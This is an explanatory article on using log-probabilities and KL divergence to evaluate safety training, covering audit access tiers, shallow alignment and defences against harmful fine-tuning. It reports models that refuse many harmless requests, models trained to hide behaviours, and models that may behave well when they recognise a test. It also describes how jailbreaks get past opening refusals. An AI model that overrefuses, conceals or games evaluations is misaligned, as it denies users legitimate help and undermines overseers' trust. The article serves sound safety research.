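# Log-probability signals in alignment evaluation: what they reveal and why access to them is restricted

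## Logits, log-probabilities and the three tiers of model access

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software around the network picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Users normally see only the chosen tokens, not the other candidates or their probabilities.

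Alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or has picked up an unnoticed disposition in training. Most evaluators read the model's text, and some also obtain the probabilities behind it, usually as natural logarithms called log-probabilities or logprobs. Logprobs reveal more than a sample of text does, and a developer can supply them without handing over the model. Developers are still wary of releasing them because they can leak details of the model's architecture.

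### From hidden state to token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that leaves the last layer at the last position is the final hidden state, h. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it has 16,384 entries. The model multiplies it by an output matrix W (the "unembedding" matrix), which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 rows in Llama's case. The result is a vector u with one score per token:

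u = W h

These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so the model applies the softmax function, which makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), a pseudocode reference, gives this step in one line as the softmax of the output matrix times the final vector h. Because h is much shorter than the logit vector u, the matrix has low rank, which attackers can exploit.

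Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, or equivalently its logit minus a term that is the same for every token:

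ln pᵢ = uᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

For "all" this comes to 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81. A log-probability is never above zero, and lower values mean less likely tokens. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, which therefore equals the difference between their logits. This difference is also the logarithm of the odds of one token against the other. Such log-odds appear throughout work on fine-tuned models because an evaluator needs only two numbers to compute them.

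The system still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one, so the same context gives the same text every time. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. Most systems fall between the two by means of a temperature τ, which divides every logit before the softmax:

p = softmax(u / τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. In the four-word example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. In evaluation, the term "log-probabilities" refers to values at τ = 1.

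Many systems also cut off the tail of the distribution before sampling. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the reason to damp the tail is that its odd tokens, though individually rare, together have enough probability to produce strange sentences fairly often. An evaluator will never see a token that the sampler has cut off, however many samples they take, even though the model gives it some probability and a different sampler could produce it.

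### Continuations, perplexity and KL divergence

A model's answer usually runs to many tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of everything before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

ln P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = Σₜ ln P(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The model need not have written the continuation. In training, developers feed a model the true text at each step, whatever the model itself would have predicted, and record the probability it gives to the next true token. An evaluator can do the same with any text, including an answer that the model would hardly ever give. Take a continuation of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.5. Its log-probability is 20 × ln 0.5, or about −13.9, which corresponds to roughly one chance in a million. An evaluator who waited for that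 exact text to appear would need about a million samples, whereas scoring it takes one pass through the network. (The score belongs to that one wording. There may be thousands of other ways to give the same answer, and a low probability for one of them does not show that the answer as a whole is improbable.)

Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they are long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the n tokens:

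perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ ln P(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

The twenty-token continuation has a perplexity of 2, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain at each step as it would be between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is hard to compare exactly between models with different tokenizers. A model and its fine-tuned descendant usually share a tokenizer, so this problem doesn't affect most of the comparisons that matter in alignment work.

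Perplexity concerns one text. To compare two models' whole distributions over the next token, evaluators use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P and Q are the two distributions and x runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is not symmetric, because KL(P ‖ Q) weights every token by its probability under P and so mostly reflects differences on tokens that are likely under P. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over answers drawn from P, so an evaluator can see where in an answer the models differ as well as by how much.

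### A worked example

Suppose a user sends a chat model a request it should refuse. Compliant answers tend to begin with "Sure" and refusals with "I", as in "I can't help with that". The invented figures below are first-token probabilities for a base model (here, the model before safety training), the aligned model that safety training produced, and the aligned model after further fine-tuning on new data.

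| First token | Base model | Aligned model | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds of "Sure" against "I" | +1.79 | −3.81 | −1.67 |

The divergence of the aligned model from its base is

KL(aligned ‖ base) = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.60) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.30) ≈ −0.07 + 1.98 − 0.11 ≈ 1.80 nats

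Nearly all of KL(aligned ‖ base) comes from "I". The probability of "Sure" fell thirtyfold, but this barely changes the divergence because the aligned model now assigns "Sure" so little probability. KL(base ‖ aligned) is about 2.22 nats, and most of it comes from "Sure". Both figures are lower bounds on the divergence over the full vocabulary, because grouping the remaining tokens together can only hide differences between the models.

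Under greedy decoding, the aligned model and the version with further fine-tuning both begin with "I" every time, and an evaluator who reads their answers sees the same refusal. However, the log-odds of "Sure" against "I" are about 2.1 nats higher in the further fine-tuned version, so the odds are more than eight times what they were. The divergence between the two versions is only 0.18 nats, and an evaluator who tracked that figure alone might well miss the change.

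An evaluator who can sample at temperature 1 can tell the two models apart from text with forty answers. A test that flags a model when three or more of the forty open with "Sure" wrongly flags the aligned model about 5% of the time and misses the altered one about as often. Log-probabilities distinguish the two models in one query. If the probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the same test would take about forty thousand answers, while the log-probabilities would still take one query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason to share log-probabilities with evaluators, who can then estimate a model's capabilities and propensities directly instead of relying on samples. One token is a crude measure of refusal, because "I" can also open "I'd be glad to", so the evaluator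 has to check what usually follows.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The access a developer grants determines how much of this arithmetic an evaluator can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) takes its terms for levels of access from security and software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator writes inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator has the full system, including its weights, activations (intermediate vectors, including hidden states) and gradients, and can fine-tune it. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the results of internal tests.

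Definitions of "grey-box" access, the middle tier, vary considerably. Casper and colleagues count neuron activations as grey-box information alongside sampling probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune a model on custom data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, system prompts and tool-call records available to a company that deploys another firm's model. The most useful definition for discussing log-probabilities is the narrowest one, which covers text and output probabilities but nothing from inside the network. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, place log-probability access in this middle tier. It is stronger than black-box access but weaker than access to the weights, because anyone who has the weights can compute the log-probabilities.

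### The dispute over text-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue against audits that rest on text alone, first because an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Such audits have therefore proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). A finite set of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. The choice of queries biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The evaluator also cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it.

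Their example of what more access would allow concerns sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. With only text, the auditor can collect answers and look for pandering, but access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way than any number of inoffensive answers.

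Cen and Alur instead ask what access every auditor should have at a minimum. They rule out training data, training procedures and an architecture without its weights, because the same ingredients can produce models that behave quite differently. They favour black-box access, in which the auditor queries the finished model. This avoids the problem, exposes few trade secrets and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. Because a black-box audit does not depend on what is inside the system, one standard procedure can serve many systems and still work if the architecture changes. They also argue that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, whereas a firm's human recruiters could give an auditor one set of judgements and apply another at work.

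The last of these claims is the weakest, because it depends on the system treating a test like any other input, and Casper and colleagues' point about developers who know the tests is a reason to doubt that. Charnock and colleagues mention a related worry, that a model may behave well because it recognises an evaluation. Otherwise the two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, and they name log-probabilities as an example of what may have to supplement it. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor fixes the tolerable rates of false alarms and misses and then uses statistics to work out what evidence is needed. The forty-answer test above is a small example. The two papers differ mostly over the kind of claim an audit has to support. An auditor can use outputs to show that a hiring tool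 discriminates, but it is much harder to vouch from outputs that a model has no hidden backdoor.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a method that intervenes on a model's internals and often finds substantial bias where an input–output test finds little. A different input–output test then confirmed the bias, which suggests that an auditor who knew what to ask could have found it from text alone. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues come closer to supporting the case for black-box audits. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it, then had an AI agent look for the behaviours with different tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target model to continue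 as raw text. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but not others.

That result concerns what an automated investigator can use, which is a narrower question than what the activations contain. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion even when a tool surfaced relevant evidence. None of their thirteen tool configurations gave the agent the target's output log-probabilities, so the benchmark does not test the middle tier.

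In principle, log-probabilities address some of Casper and colleagues' objections but not others. They show how close a model came to giving a different answer, so if a developer trained away a bad answer on a known test, the probabilities might still show a trace of it. They also support attacks that search for a harmful prompt by tracking increases in a target token's probability, although Casper and colleagues regard many such attacks as inefficient substitutes for gradients. The evaluator still has to find the right prompt, because a backdoor may not affect the probabilities on prompts that lack its trigger. Log-probabilities also keep most of the practical advantages that Cen and Alur claim for black-box audits, since the same procedure can work on many language models if it accounts for their different tokenizers.

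### Grades of grey-box access

Output probabilities come in several forms, and the form available often determines whether a method will work at all. Charnock and colleagues list log-probabilities and logits separately.

The most limited grade of log-probability access provides only top-k log-probabilities for generated tokens. At each step of the model's answer, the evaluator receives the k most likely next tokens and their log-probabilities. In the worked example, this would be enough to detect the further fine-tuning if "Sure" and "I" were both in the top k. The last token on the list also sets an upper limit on the probability of any token outside it, but this limit may be far too high to be informative about the rare outputs that worry safety evaluators. The evaluator also receives log-probabilities only along the answer the model generates. If that answer begins with "I", the evaluator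 sees which tokens might follow "I" but not what the model would have written after "Sure".

Log-probabilities for a continuation that the evaluator supplies remove that restriction. The evaluator can score a complete harmful answer and compare it with a complete refusal, or measure the perplexity of a document that the model may have been trained on. Prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer for it to continue, is a partial substitute. The evaluator can add the continuation one token at a time and look up each next token in the top-k list. This fails when a token is not on the list, which may happen at the first word of a harmful answer if the model is well trained.

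An evaluator with logits over the full vocabulary can compute KL divergence exactly and rank every token, including those nobody thought to ask about. Full log-probabilities are almost equivalent, because they determine the logits up to a single additive constant, which does not affect the probabilities.

An evaluator can learn much more from any of these grades of access with the same numbers for the base model. Calculating the 2.1-nat shift in the worked example requires numbers from both models, and the further fine-tuned model's 0.15 for "Sure" means little to someone who doesn't know that it used to be 0.02. If both models return only top-k lists, some comparisons may be impossible because a token on one list may be missing from the other. For a model with published weights, the evaluator can often download the earlier version as well. For a proprietary model, the developer has to keep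 the earlier version available and agree to serve it, which is a separate concession. Charnock and colleagues therefore list checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training, as a separate item.

None of these grades of access includes the model's hidden states, which an evaluator can read only with white-box access. The full logits are the product of the output matrix and the final hidden state, but an evaluator who receives only the logits has neither the matrix nor the hidden state. The vectors in earlier layers are not part of the output.

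## KL divergence from the base model: how far into an answer safety training reaches

An evaluator with full output probabilities for an aligned model and its base can find where in an answer safety training changed the model's predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for two open-weight chat models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found the largest changes in the first few tokens. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment, in which training changes the base model's distribution mainly at the opening, enough to produce a refusal, and leaves its predictions for the rest of the answer mostly unchanged.

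A model aligned in this way can still pass an ordinary safety test. Suppose safety training made "Sure" thirty times less likely as an opening, as in the worked example above, but changed nothing after that first token. An evaluator who reads a handful of answers will probably see only refusals, but whenever the model does open with "Sure", it will continue exactly as the base model would.

### Divergence at each position

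Qi and colleagues used the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse. Because an aligned model would rarely write harmful answers, they had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write one for each request. These answers stay fixed, so the base and aligned models process the same text.

At position k, each model receives the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer y, and returns its distribution over the next token. The measurement is the KL divergence between the two distributions, with the aligned model first:

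Dₖ(x, y) = KL( P_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

The calculation is then repeated at the next position in the fixed answer. Averaging Dₖ over all the answers gives one point on a curve of divergence against position.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each paired with its chat version, the curve is far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B, also with HEx-PHI requests, which falls from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on.

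Qi and colleagues describe this as the model spending most of its KL "budget" on the opening, which is a little loose. The divergences at each position add up to the divergence over whole answers only if the answers come from the aligned model, and an aligned model would hardly ever get twenty tokens into one of these. The curve shows how differently the aligned model and its base would continue a harmful answer already written up to each position. That is a sensible thing to measure when studying safety, but the area under the curve is not the total amount of change.

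Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to change its predictions late in an answer. Supervised fine-tuning has no examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, because human demonstrators do not write them. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself writes, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a gradient-based explanation. Under the paper's assumptions, the base model's predictions at late positions respond only weakly to changes in its weights, so a training step mostly changes the early ones, whatever the alignment objective. Bach and colleagues also attribute the pattern to a training signal that weakens with position.

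### The same decline on ordinary answers

The curve also falls for requests that aren't harmful. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had already compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 varied instructions. They generated each answer with the chat model, using greedy decoding. At every position, they found the base model's rank for the token the chat model chose, and they sorted the positions into three classes by that rank.

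| Class of position | Rank of the chosen token in the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1st | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2nd or 3rd | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4th or lower | 7.8% |

(Lin and colleagues report 77.7% for the first class and 92.2% for the first two together; the other shares follow by subtraction. Elsewhere they put the shifted share at 5–7% for three pairs of models, including Mistral and its instruction-tuned version, which does not quite match.)

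Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried the factual content of an answer were mostly unshifted. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. They then showed that, with a system prompt and three well-chosen examples, some base models could match their fine-tuned versions without further training.

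This classification needs much less access than a KL curve, because the evaluator only has to see the base model's three most likely tokens at each position of a supplied text. However, ranks don't show the size of a change. A token whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.99 counts as unshifted if it was already the base model's most likely token.

Lin and colleagues also found that KL divergence fell as answers went on, while the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose, coming close to 1 near the end. This is at least partly because earlier text increasingly constrains what can follow, so two competent models will tend to agree on late tokens whatever training separates them. The same must be true to some extent of Qi and colleagues' harmful answers. A low divergence at position 50 is therefore weak evidence that safety training failed to reach that far, and the case for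 shallow alignment has to rest on experiments that change the model or the opening of its answer and observe the result.

### A refusal opening for a pretrained model

In one such experiment, which involved no training, Qi and colleagues started the pretrained models' answers with refusal openings typical of the chat models and let the pretrained models continue. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. GPT-4 scored each result from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

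| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% harmful | 85.4% harmful |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, models without safety training were nearly as safe by this measure as their chat versions, which scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) without being given an opening. The pretrained models had evidently learnt from ordinary text that "I apologize, but I cannot" is rarely followed by what was requested. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, and the KL curve is the evidence that actual safety training uses it. Attacks that get a model past its opening refusal exploit this shortcut, because the model's later predictions still resemble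 the base model's.

Qi and colleagues also tried to make safety training reach further into the answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learnt to refuse immediately, and half the time after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers. Divergence from the pretrained model rose at later positions. Across eight tests of different attacks, success rates fell from 36.5–84.3% to 1.0–19.0%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Higher late divergence accompanied better safety here, but the researchers had chosen training data that would push later predictions towards refusal. Data that pushed them towards anything else could have raised divergence just as much.

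### Holding the first tokens in place

Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly erodes a chat model's confidence in its refusal tokens. If the opening tokens carry most of the alignment, then protecting them should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss function that limits how far fine-tuning can move each token from the aligned model:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) ln σ( βₜ ln [ P_new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ] )

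Here P_new is the model being trained, P_aligned is the model at the start of that training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. When βₜ is close to zero, the loss behaves like ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of each training token. When βₜ is large, raising a token's probability above its value under P_aligned barely lowers the loss.

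The gradient makes the mechanism plainer. At each position it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ [ ln P_aligned(yₜ | …) − ln P_new(yₜ | …) ] )

At the start of training the two models are identical and the weight is 1. If training then makes a token e times more likely, a rise of one nat, the weight drops to 0.24 with βₜ = 2 but only to 0.95 with βₜ = 0.1. At the lower weight, further training has much less effect on that token. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for later tokens. The calculation uses only the log-probabilities that the two models give to the training text.

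They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmful datasets and three harmless ones, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.7% or lower in every test. The constrained runs also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without it, a few full-sized steps could damage the alignment before the constraint takes effect, because the weight starts at 1.

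| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor data, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

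For the harmful questions and answers and the backdoor data, nearly all of the improvement comes from adding the constraint to the warm-up. Both are needed for the obedience data, where compliance was 44.8% with only the warm-up, 69.6% with only the constraint, and 8.1% with both. For the dialogue summaries and database queries, most of the benefit comes from the warm-up, which alone cuts compliance after ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum from 23.4% to 3.8%. Qi and colleagues' main comparison is between constrained training with a warm-up and ordinary training without one, so it overstates what the constraint contributes in those cases.

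Varying β supports the claim about early tokens. With a weak constraint (β = 0.1) at every position, the model complied with 86.2% of harmful requests after training on the harmful question-and-answer data. A strong constraint (β = 2) at every position cut that to 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8k fell to 2.1%, against 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Strongly constraining only the first five tokens gave 4.6% compliance and 37.4% accuracy. The refusals mostly survived even though later tokens were nearly free to change, which is hard to explain unless refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. Gemma gave similar results on the harmful data, with compliance falling from 81.6% to 1.9% for the question-and-answer set.

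### Which tokens the base model still favours

A KL value is a single number for the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show which tokens account for the difference. Bach and colleagues count what they call base-favoured tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In the first three positions, they found about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From position 15 onwards, the counts were 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common structural words, and few were harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues interpret them as signs that safety training only partly shifted the model's general writing style.

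That reading is open to question. Because probabilities sum to one, any two distributions that differ must each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, so finding some base-favoured tokens is not evidence of unfinished training. Bach and colleagues also attribute the high early counts to competition between old and new preferences and the lower late counts to too little training, which leaves it unclear what count a fully trained model should have. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is from a different release, so part of the gap may be unrelated to safety.

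Their intervention is stronger evidence that the base-favoured tokens, though mostly innocuous, together help return a model to its base's behaviour. At each step of generation, they lowered these tokens' scores in proportion to the gap between the two models' logits. Divergence from the base rose to about 10.0 early in the answer and 6.0 later, and the success rate of one attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two.

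### Sustained divergence in reasoning models

Some later training methods produce a flatter curve. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It rewarded an explicit assessment of the request's safety in the reasoning, the absence of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice within safe limits. Divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. The general data serve as a control, and the low divergence there suggests that training did not simply change the model everywhere. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8.

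These curves are not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues'. The "base" here is a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model that had already learnt to reason and follow instructions, so the divergence reflects only the last round of training. That round also taught the model to reason in set steps, assessing the request, identifying the malicious intent, justifying its judgement, refusing and redirecting, in that order. This new format would raise the divergence throughout a long response even if the model's judgement were no better.

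Sun and colleagues' model became safer, but it also wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests built to provoke such mistakes, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.3%. An evaluator relying on the two curves could see high divergence on harmful requests and low divergence on general tasks, which looks ideal, and still miss that the model refuses harmless questions because they resemble dangerous ones.

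The shape of the curve also doesn't reliably predict the safety scores. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports low or steadily declining divergence for models trained with the earlier methods STAR-1 and SafeChain, and treats this as a sign of shallow alignment. Yet when Sun and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models, STAR-1 resisted 99.0% of the direct harmful requests in one benchmark and 89.6% of a set of jailbreak prompts, while SafeChain resisted only 57.2% and 58.8%. The curves and the scores come from separate papers and may not concern identical models, but a diagnosis that applies to both methods evidently misses something important.

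Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, go further by making use of this concentration. Their models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. They found that the effect of training was concentrated in this brief deliberation, yet the models became much safer. Over five sets of harmful conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Wrongful refusals also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama on one benchmark. A change confined to a short span can be effective if that span contains a sound decision and the rest of the answer follows from it, but the reply will also follow a wrong decision.

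### Style, direction and choice of text

Changes of style can account for much of a divergence. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model with and without instructions to refuse harmful requests, and found that about 8% of tokens carried more than 80% of the total divergence. Of these, the paper classified 71.0% of the tokens and 51.7% of the divergence as unrelated to safety, including function words and changes of confidence in a token that both versions ranked first. These proportions may not carry over to a comparison between a trained model and its base, because the study varied only the prompt, but they do make it risky to treat all divergence as related to safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) addresses the same problem in training by calculating the divergence over only a chosen set of safety tokens.

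High divergence at the start of an answer is ambiguous for a similar reason. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless summaries and database queries, the gradients were again largest at the first few tokens. The chat model gave high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples went straight to the answer. An evaluator who saw a large shift at the start could not tell from its position whether the model had stopped refusing or had stopped opening with a pleasantry.

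What the curve shows depends on the text used to compare the models. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, which test whether the aligned model would turn to refusal partway through an answer it would seldom give. Lin and colleagues used the aligned model's own answers, which show how its normal behaviour differs from the base model's. On a harmful request, such an answer would usually be a refusal from start to finish. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used text from the unsafe model. They had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful prompts and compared its predictions with those of a copy that had safety instructions. Divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after the 30th. The tokens with the largest divergence included "Sure" and "Certainly", but also "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold type.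 The early peak appears on all three kinds of text, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the jailbroken GPT-3.5 answers.

The direction of the divergence matters most late in an answer, where a rare token may be the important one. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the base model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to a token that would begin a refusal, and the aligned model assigns it 0.05. If the relative odds of all other tokens are the same in both models, KL(aligned ‖ base) is about 0.26 nats, while KL(base ‖ aligned) is only about 0.05. Fu and colleagues used a symmetric version that combines both directions.

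A 5% chance of abandoning the answer at each token would stop it within fifty tokens about 92% of the time, so both of those numbers matter even though they are small compared with an opening divergence of 1.8. A different model could show the same 0.26 nats because training made it prefer bulleted lists, and it would finish the answer. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to check which tokens gained probability, or let the model continue from that point and read what it writes.

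## Probabilities of refusals and of harmful outputs too rare to sample

Refusals draw on a small vocabulary, so an evaluator can track the probabilities of particular tokens instead of a divergence over all of them. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) find these tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base model, then try to keep them likely during further training. An evaluator can also choose a harmful answer the model should never give and measure its probability, even when that probability is far too low for the answer to appear in a test.

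### Safety tokens

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful questions and kept its safe answers. They then ran both the instruct model and the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B over those answers, and at each position t they compared the two models' probabilities for every token v in the vocabulary:

Δₜ(v) = P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Averaging Δₜ(v) over all positions and answers gives each token a score, d(v). The 50 highest-scoring tokens are the "safety tokens". The top ten for Qwen are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Separate lists for Llama and Gemma models include "request" and "fulfill".

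Few of these words relate to safety on their own. The method uses only answers to harmful questions, so it cannot separate the vocabulary of refusal from the general style of a chat model. It also averages raw differences in probability, which favours common tokens and gives little weight to a rare refusal token that becomes somewhat more likely late in an answer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the safety tokens matter by changing the tokens' logits during generation. Adding 5 to each logit, which multiplies the token's odds against any token outside the list by about 148, cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens raised it only to 41.5%. The same changes to 50 random tokens had almost no effect. They conclude that the aligned model depends strongly on its safety tokens, but they appear to have run this test on the pretrained model. They name the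 model as Qwen2.5-7B, and its starting rate of 33.5% is far above the 3.0% they report for the instruct version on the same benchmark. The test therefore shows that these tokens can make a model without safety training refuse, much as Qi and colleagues' supplied refusal openings did, but it is weaker evidence that an aligned model would fail without them.

They also fine-tuned the instruct model on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. During training, the average probability of the safety tokens on harmful prompts and the share of safe answers fell together, so the experiment does not show that the probabilities would have given an earlier warning than the answers themselves.

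### Keeping the safety tokens likely

Wang and colleagues' training method, PACT, adds a penalty when the model's distribution over the safety tokens departs from the aligned model's. The penalty gives more weight to safety tokens with a higher d(v) and leaves tokens outside this set largely free to change. The aligned model's distribution also depends on the training example. If the example is a harmful question with a harmful answer already under way, even the aligned model no longer assigns much probability to a refusal, so matching it preserves very little of the refusal behavior. PACT therefore takes a second set of logits from the aligned model with the question removed and mixes the two sets, giving the second more weight near the start of the answer.

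The main tests used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark that succeeded. For comparison, it includes Qi and colleagues' constraint, which protects the first few positions regardless of the token.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues' constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
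| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 16.0 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

Accuracy on the task itself was at most about three points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Training took 1.6 times as long.

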